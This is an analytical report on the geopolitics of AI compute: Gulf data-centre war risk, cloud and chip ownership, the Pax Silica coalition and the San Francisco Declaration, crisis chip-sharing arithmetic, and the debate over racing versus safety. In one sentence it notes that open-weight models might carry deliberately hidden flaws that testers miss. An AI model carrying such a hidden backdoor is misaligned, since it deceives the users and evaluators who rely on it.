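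Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two war scenarios. A short war that delayed projects by six months and added insurance costs would put the UAE 1.7% behind the United States. A longer war that delayed projects by a year, raised construction costs by 20% and added annual insurance premiums of 1% of the investment would put it 7.8% behind, in sixth place.

Even the second scenario may be too mild. The report cites one estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. An owner that insured its whole investment at that rate would pay five times as much as in the model.

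Gulf governments have kept building. In September, G42 said work in Abu Dhabi was going as planned, but people familiar with the project told Reuters that the rest of the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. Dispersing the sites would limit the damage from any one strike but give the UAE more places to defend. In Saudi Arabia, state-backed Humain still plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, according to the newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

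Electricity may limit these plans even in peacetime. The Abu Dhabi campus alone could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If the world's AI data centres drew 100 gigawatts all year, they would use 876 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the Gulf states together generated in 2023.

Gulf governments also have close ties to China and an interest in using AI for surveillance. A coalition of democracies would have little control over how they used the computing power on their soil, beyond threatening to withhold new chips. The Gulf is therefore a reasonable place to serve nearby customers who keep backups elsewhere, but a poor place for compute that democracies would need in a war. A democratic host isn't necessarily safe either, since Israel, like the Gulf states, is within range of Iran's missiles.

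### Who controls the models and the cloud

American companies develop the leading closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or a cloud company it has approved. Chinese companies develop the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database.

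China's open models are popular partly because they are free to download, but China's six leading AI companies have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

The three biggest cloud computing companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American and together hold 63% of the market. Akimitsu's figures give the market a concentration score (HHI) of 1,410, which looks competitive, but that counts each company separately. Grouping companies by country raises the score to at least 3,969, so a European customer worried about American sanctions has fewer alternatives than the lower score suggests.

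Ownership of AI chips is also becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most leading AI developers rent at least some of their chips from companies like these. A company in one country can therefore develop a model that runs on chips owned by a company in another, inside a data centre in a third.

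Governments can easily misjudge their position as a result. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies are headquartered with where they do the work. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those is located in Switzerland. Vietnam has four positions on its territory, while Vietnamese companies are linked to only one. Liu and Turobov point out that neither having the headquarters nor hosting the work is enough to give a government control.

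### What a host country gains

A country that hosts an American company's data centre can tax it, inspect it and make it follow local privacy law. The country also gets construction work and some permanent jobs, and can require the owner to work with local companies or keep certain data in the country. Governments can bargain more easily with a company that has billions of dollars' worth of equipment on their territory than with one that serves their citizens from abroad.

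Local data centres also respond faster, though this rarely matters yet. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to travel the 8,000 kilometres from Oregon to Tokyo through optical fibre, so a request and its reply take at least 80 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice, but a factory robot might need a quicker response.

The owner keeps control of most of what makes the site useful. Its engineers manage the software, often from another country, and the developer decides which models customers can use. The host could seize the building in an emergency, but it would then have to run thousands of accelerators without the owner's passwords, staff or updates. How much a country could keep using after a dispute depends on who owns the chips and which model they run:

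| Arrangement | What the host controls | What others could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned chips, closed American model | Permits, power, taxes and data rules | Computing time, the model, updates and new chips |
| Locally owned chips, closed American model | Also who gets computing time | The model, updates and new chips |
| Locally owned chips, open-weight model | Also its copy of the model | Newer versions of the model and new chips |

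The third arrangement gives a country the most independence, but today it usually means using a weaker model, often a Chinese one. Running a Chinese model on local chips keeps users' data out of China, but it doesn't remove any political bias the model learned in training, and testers might miss a deliberately hidden flaw. France's Mistral and some American companies also release open-weight models, which are less risky but don't perform as well. A government could use an open-weight model as a backup for essential services and buy better closed models for everything else.

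Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that hosts could eventually gain leverage like that of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. They think even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute might be enough if a country or bloc could credibly take it offline. The comparison only partly works, because an oil producer that stops pumping can sell the oil later, while an accelerator with a four-year life loses a quarter of that life if it sits idle for a year. The owner could also move urgent work to other countries and stop investing in the host. A threat to switch off a data centre would be most effective during a shortage, when the owner had no spare accelerators elsewhere.

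## Pax Silica and the case for and against a coalition of democracies

Each government along the AI supply chain can obstruct the others, but none can cheaply do without them. Having every major region make its own chips would cost at least $900 billion upfront, by the 2021 industry estimate. Governments have therefore tried several times to work together. The biggest attempt so far is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*. They have promised each other very little, some of them are not democracies, and Taiwan has not signed.

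### From Chip 4 to Pax Silica

During the Cold War, Western governments used a committee called CoCom to agree on which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. They dissolved it in 1994. Russia belongs to its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, and can block changes to the control lists, so the United States and its allies have to coordinate chip controls some other way.

In March 2022, the United States proposed a group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan that became known as "Chip 4". South Korea hesitated because China and Hong Kong bought about 60% of its chip exports, and Samsung and SK Hynix had large fabs in China. Senior officials from the four first met by video in February 2023 and discussed how to warn each other of shortages. The group produced few other public results. It also left out the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

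Pax Silica covers many more countries and products. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. In January 2026 remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he divided the work into membership, policy and projects, of which membership has moved fastest.

### What the signatories have agreed

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the coalition's founding text, is only about 500 words long in the Lithuanian government's copy. It covers AI models, software, networks, chips, manufacturing, transport, minerals and energy. For most of these, the signatories "encourage", "support" or "seek" cooperation. One of their firmest promises, on advanced AI technology, is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". A government could refuse a partner's request for accelerators and still claim to have kept that promise.

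The Pax Silica declaration has no budget, shared stocks, rules for dividing scarce goods or procedure for disputes. It doesn't use the word "democracy" or name China, although its passages about overcapacity and dumping clearly refer to China. According to Tao (2026), in the Chinese state-media article *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, the European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding.

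The declaration is still better for buyers than the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule and its import caps. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it a complete reversal of that approach, because the United States now offers its partners the full range of American AI technology and has so far attached no licensing requirements. The offer also benefits American companies, which want partners to build on their products before Chinese ones become established.

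On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security and that protecting AI supply chains takes a coordinated effort (The Hitavada, *Ahead of QUAD*, 2026). One aim is to stop unauthorised transfers of technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

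The new declaration is very broad. According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report, "sensitive technologies" include software and know-how as well as the parts, raw materials and equipment needed to make a product. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, power systems and communications. The declaration could therefore cover a chip factory, a rare-earth mine and a container port. But the governments haven't agreed on a common list of technologies to control or on binding limits on exports to China.

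They did propose five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of advanced AI in industry, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of technology. Any detailed rules for Pax Silica will probably start in these groups.

### Who has signed

Reports disagree about which countries founded Pax Silica. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* includes the Netherlands and the UAE among the founders. Both attended the first summit, but neither is on the official list of signatories from 12 December 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) lists seven signatories: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

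Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026. India signed on 20 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). The European Union signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Tao reports that the Netherlands, Germany and Greece announced their participation at the second summit that month.

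| | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan, Israel | December 2025 | Signed |
| Netherlands | June 2026 | Not among the first ten |
| Taiwan | Takes part without signing | Not among the first ten |
| Australia, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | December 2025 | Signed |
| Qatar, UAE | January 2026 | Signed |
| India | February 2026 | Signed |
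| European Union | June 2026 | Not among the first ten |

The Financial Times expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco Declaration later that week, according to 凤凰网, but it is unclear whether they did. Some EU governments worried that the American proposals were too broad and could restrict Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy.

Taiwan causes most of the confusion about Pax Silica's membership numbers. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, while the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* correctly calls Taiwan a non-signatory participant. The United States and nearly all the other signatories don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and its signature next to theirs would anger Beijing. Officials choose their words accordingly. For example, *Participation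 of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, counts representatives of 35 "countries and regions" in the June summit's group photo.

Taiwan can share information and attend meetings without signing, but its absence would matter more if the members made binding rules. A plan for sharing accelerators in a crisis would be of little use unless it covered TSMC, so the United States would probably have to negotiate a parallel agreement with Taiwan, as it did for tariffs and investment in January 2026. The Netherlands was not among the first ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration either, so the declaration began without the home governments of TSMC and ASML, the two companies that are hardest to replace.

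### What is binding, funded or running

| Part of Pax Silica | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | Signed, not legally binding |
| San Francisco Declaration | Signed by ten governments, no binding export limits |
| Five working groups | Proposed |
| Pax Silica Fund, $250 million | Announced, no confirmed spending |
| "Silicon Highway" for cargo, up to $50 million | Applications closed, no confirmed award |
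| Industrial hub in the Philippines | Planned, with disputes over land and law |
| Summits | Two held |

The fund is the best-known project. The State Department announced on 26 March that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. But the department still needed to work with Congress to allocate the money. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found no records showing how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

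Even if Congress provides the full $250 million, it would buy roughly one EUV machine, and it is about a thousandth of what TSMC plans to invest in Arizona. The money would go much further in minerals, where it is four times what a three-year American supply of gallium would cost. It could also support a few small refineries if other investors joined in.

The Silicon Highway is meant to speed up shipments between trusted partners, beginning in Panama. Exporters would get cryptographic proof of what is in a shipment, software would assess its risk, and customs officers would let approved cargo through faster. In June, Helberg said it would "transform how trusted partners move critical goods", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The State Department invited applications on 12 August and closed them eight days later. The public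 listing showed an estimated total budget of $0, although the department had spoken of up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times notes that the $0 figure doesn't prove the money was unavailable, but as of 17 November it could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

Faster customs would do more to curb smuggling than to ease shortages. Accelerators usually travel by air, and the main delay is in manufacturing. But shipments would be harder to divert if they had to be verified at both ends, and governments might then allow more sales to countries they now treat as risky.

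The United States and the Philippines announced a 4,000-acre industrial hub in the Philippines in April 2026. The following month, the head of the Philippine agency in charge of the site said that the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. Farmers' groups oppose the hub because they expect it to take agricultural land. Disputes like these can delay a project for years, and even without delays the hub wouldn't make leading-edge chips.

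Some of the most useful joint work between these countries began outside Pax Silica. The gallium project at Alcoa's Australian refinery, which predates the first Pax Silica summit by two months, has an identifiable product, site and set of backers. Most of Pax Silica's own plans still lack these. After that summit, The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* asked whether the grouping would change investment or end up as a well-meant declaration, and a year later it is still mostly a declaration.

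### What a working alliance would need

Oil importers built a much stronger arrangement after the Arab embargo of 1973. They founded the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Its founding treaty provides for members to cut consumption and share the remaining oil if the group loses 7% of its supply. Members have never used the full sharing system, but they have released stocks together several times, including after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

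Chips go out of date, so a coalition would do better to stockpile minerals and spare parts. Sharing a stockpile can reduce the amount needed. Suppose two countries each have a 10% chance in any year of losing their supply of a material, and each would then need 100 tonnes. With separate stockpiles, they would have to store 200 tonnes in total. If the losses are independent, both countries would need the material in only 1% of years, so a shared 100 tonnes would be enough in the other 99%. But if China banned exports to both at once, they would need the full 200 tonnes. A coalition should therefore base the size of its stocks on the risk of an embargo on several members at once.

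Members would also need rules for dividing scarce chips. Suppose three members normally order a million accelerators a year between them, and a crisis cuts the supply to 300,000. They could all take the same percentage cut. Or they could cover everyone's essential needs first, such as hospitals and defence, and divide the remaining accelerators in proportion to each member's other orders:

| | Normal orders | Essential needs | Same percentage cut | Essentials first |
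|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 600,000 | 60,000 | 180,000 | 145,000 |
| Member B | 300,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 98,000 |
| Member C | 100,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 58,000 |

With equal cuts, Member C can't meet its essential needs while Member A has three times what it needs. Meeting everyone's essential needs first solves this, but leaves Member A with about 35,000 fewer accelerators. In practice, Member A would be the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and could use its own laws to put American orders first. The United States might still agree if Member C made something it couldn't do without, such as photoresist. Governments would have to settle this before a crisis, while nobody yet knows who will be short. They would also need to check each other's figures, because every member would have a reason to exaggerate its essential needs.

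Joint investment addresses a different problem. A backup supplier also benefits countries that didn't pay for it, so each country may invest too little on its own. Suppose it costs $100 million to bring a second maker of packaging film up to standard, and the expected benefit to each of five countries is $40 million. No country would pay for it alone, but their combined benefit would be $200 million. The Pax Silica Fund could make this kind of investment with the money it is supposed to have.

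Finally, members need a way to settle disputes. When Japan restricted chip materials in 2019, South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization, but there was still no ruling when Japan lifted its controls and South Korea dropped the case in 2023. Even a ruling might not have settled the dispute, because the organisation's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked new judges, and governments can claim an exception for national security.

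A coalition could require members to give notice before restricting exports to one another, and to keep exporting while an independent panel considers the case. Such a panel would be useful to the Dutch government now, since the MATCH Act would let the United States override Dutch decisions about ASML. But the United States would have to accept that the panel might rule against it.

### The case for a coalition

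Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that democracies should build AI infrastructure together because their strengths complement each other. American companies have the leading models and most of the accelerators but struggle to get electricity. Carnegie estimates that Finland and Canada could host data centres almost as profitably as the United States. Australia has minerals and alumina refineries, while Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan make products that all the data centres need. A coalition could use sites and suppliers in all these countries without each member paying to duplicate every step at home.

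A coalition might also make economic coercion less effective. A formal promise to share supplies would be more dependable than the rerouting that seems to have reduced the effect of China's 2024 antimony ban. China could stop exports to the whole coalition, but then its own exporters would lose far more business, and more governments would pay for new refineries.

Some supporters also want a coalition because of what it could do with advanced AI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and limit its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking tools. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that the coalition's rivals would eventually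 prefer accepting the offer to competing.

His later writing puts more emphasis on using a lead to be careful. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that withholding chips and tools could slow autocracies by a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more safely. He also warned that democratic governments might turn AI against their own citizens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, although he opposes a general pause. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from some of these policies.

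A lead gives developers time for safety work, but they can use it up quickly. Suppose a coalition is 12 months ahead and waits 75 days after each of four major advances. If its rivals don't slow down too, the waits total 300 days and use up about ten months of its lead. A coalition with no lead would fall behind during the first wait.

However, a lead over China doesn't oblige anyone to use the extra time for safety. American developers also compete with each other, and a company that stops to run more tests may lose customers to another American company. They would need a common rule, which for now depends much more on American law than on any alliance, because American companies develop nearly all the leading models outside China. The Pax Silica Declaration mentions "trustworthy systems" but does not require anyone to test a model or delay its release.

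### Members that are not democracies

Qatar and the UAE have both signed the two declarations, and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classes all three as "not free". Critics can fairly ask why a group that includes them but not Taiwan should call itself a defence of democracy.

Pax Silica's texts refer to "trusted partners" rather than democracies, and the State Department chose members mainly for what they can supply. Before the war with Iran, for example, Taiwan got most of its helium from Qatar. Excluding Qatar would have made the group more democratic but wouldn't have given Taiwan another source. The Gulf states also have money to invest, and Kazakhstan has minerals.

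The risk a member poses depends on what the coalition entrusts to it. If Qatar stopped selling helium, chipmakers could outbid other buyers for the rest of the world's supply, as they did in 2026. But if the UAE seized a data centre, it would have thousands of accelerators and perhaps a copy of a leading model. Amodei raised this danger in January 2026, though he considered it smaller than the danger from China, which can develop advanced AI itself. A coalition could buy minerals from almost anyone but keep model weights and its largest data centres in countries with independent courts and elected governments, though Pax Silica does not yet make this distinction.

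### Can partners rely on Washington?

ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, written shortly after the first summit, noted that the United States decided to let Nvidia sell H200 accelerators to China in the same week that it asked its partners to protect advanced technology. At the June 2026 summit, an American diplomat said that advanced chips must remain in the hands of trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). The H200 sales were still legal at the time. A Dutch official might reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers while Nvidia keeps some.

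Partners also have to worry about American demands. Tao cites a Euronews report that France, one of the initiative's strongest critics in the EU, described it as an attempt to "colonize Europe". The United States has no treaty obligations under Pax Silica, so it could withdraw at any time, and a future president might see the initiative as a predecessor's project.

Supporters of Pax Silica can answer that the United States needs ASML's machines and Japanese photoresist whoever is president. Bean acknowledges that critics find the initiative non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Countries that stayed outside would remain exposed to American export controls and would have even less chance to influence them.

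These replies are good reasons to join the group but weaker reasons to depend on it. Until Washington accepts rules that limit its own behaviour, a partner would be wise to keep some alternatives. The EU seems to agree, because shortly before it signed, the European Commission adopted a package on technological sovereignty that included its plan for a second Chips Act.

### A grouping without the United States

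Some leaders of middle powers, countries with less influence than the United States or China but more than most, want their countries to rely on each other instead. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together so that the great powers couldn't pressure them one at a time. Canada has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

Some democracies have begun to cooperate on AI safety. On 9 November 2026, nine governments, including those of Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, signed the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, publish findings that aren't sensitive, and warn each other about serious incidents. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed,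 but the US government did not. The declaration does not cover chip supplies.

Such a group could have enormous leverage in the supply chain. Together, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make the EUV machines, their mirrors, most of the resist and HBM, and nearly all the processors for leading accelerators. But they would still need American design software and light sources, and they have little AI compute. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on American military support. The group and the United States could each stop the other's production, and neither could quickly replace the lost supplies.

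The middle powers are therefore more likely to benefit from negotiating with Washington as a group than from breaking away. The United States has usually dealt with the Netherlands and Japan separately on export controls, and the Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe has less bargaining power because it lacks a cohesive chip policy. If the Dutch, Germans, Japanese and South Koreans agreed on a common position about, for example, servicing machines in China, American negotiators would find it harder to impose their own. The four countries could work out such a position inside Pax Silica.

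### The danger of speeding up a race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, attacked the entente proposal days after Amodei published it. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argued that companies are closer to building AI that surpasses humans than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, even the winner of a race would lose control of its AI, so a lead would be worthless. He wanted the United States and China each to adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest.

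Trying to win could also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if one country seemed close to dominating AI, its rivals might sabotage its projects, perhaps by hacking or even bombing data centres. China might also respond by spending more on its own AI industry, as Chinese firms did after earlier chip controls.

Supporters of a coalition reply that China was already racing. It set targets for chip self-sufficiency in 2015, seven years before the main American controls. Supporters doubt it would abandon AI if democracies stopped cooperating, and argue that withholding chips slows the more dangerous competitor. Control over chips could also make a slowdown in AI development easier to enforce, because training the most advanced models takes large numbers of chips, which inspectors can count.

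A shared gallium stockpile, or a backup packaging plant outside Taiwan, takes nothing away from China and gives it little reason to speed up. Export controls and a declared aim of military superiority give it much more reason. Governments could agree on the first kind of cooperation while still arguing about the second, but the San Francisco Declaration covers both supply security and the protection of sensitive technology. The argument that a lead makes AI safer also depends on the coalition's willingness to slow down once it is ahead. If its members keep trying to extend their lead, Tegmark's criticism is hard to answer.

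### China's objection

On 16 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and saying that countries shouldn't divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, according to 凤凰网. The state-run Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accused them of politicising and blockading the supply chain. Ding Chun, a professor at Fudan University, warned Europeans in an interview with Tao that they might have to follow American rules and buy more American products.

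Ding's warning overlaps with what French and Dutch officials also say, so governments can't dismiss it as propaganda. The complaint about politicisation is less credible, because China has itself restricted exports of gallium, graphite and rare earths, sometimes in open retaliation. It also promotes its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

Pax Silica is also not especially small or closed. By August 2026, 35 countries had signed a separate statement under the initiative, and ITIF says this statement focuses on wider access to AI. There is demand for such access. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations before a United Nations meeting on AI in which governments were the only group to put help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Poorer countries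 may care more about whether a group offers chips, training and electricity they can afford than about who belongs to it.

Countries can still join both Pax Silica and China's organisation, as Singapore and Kazakhstan have, but they may not always be free to accept help from both sides. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the United States planned to tell its partners to pick a side in the AI race. If it insists on that, China's description of Pax Silica as an exclusive circle will become more accurate.
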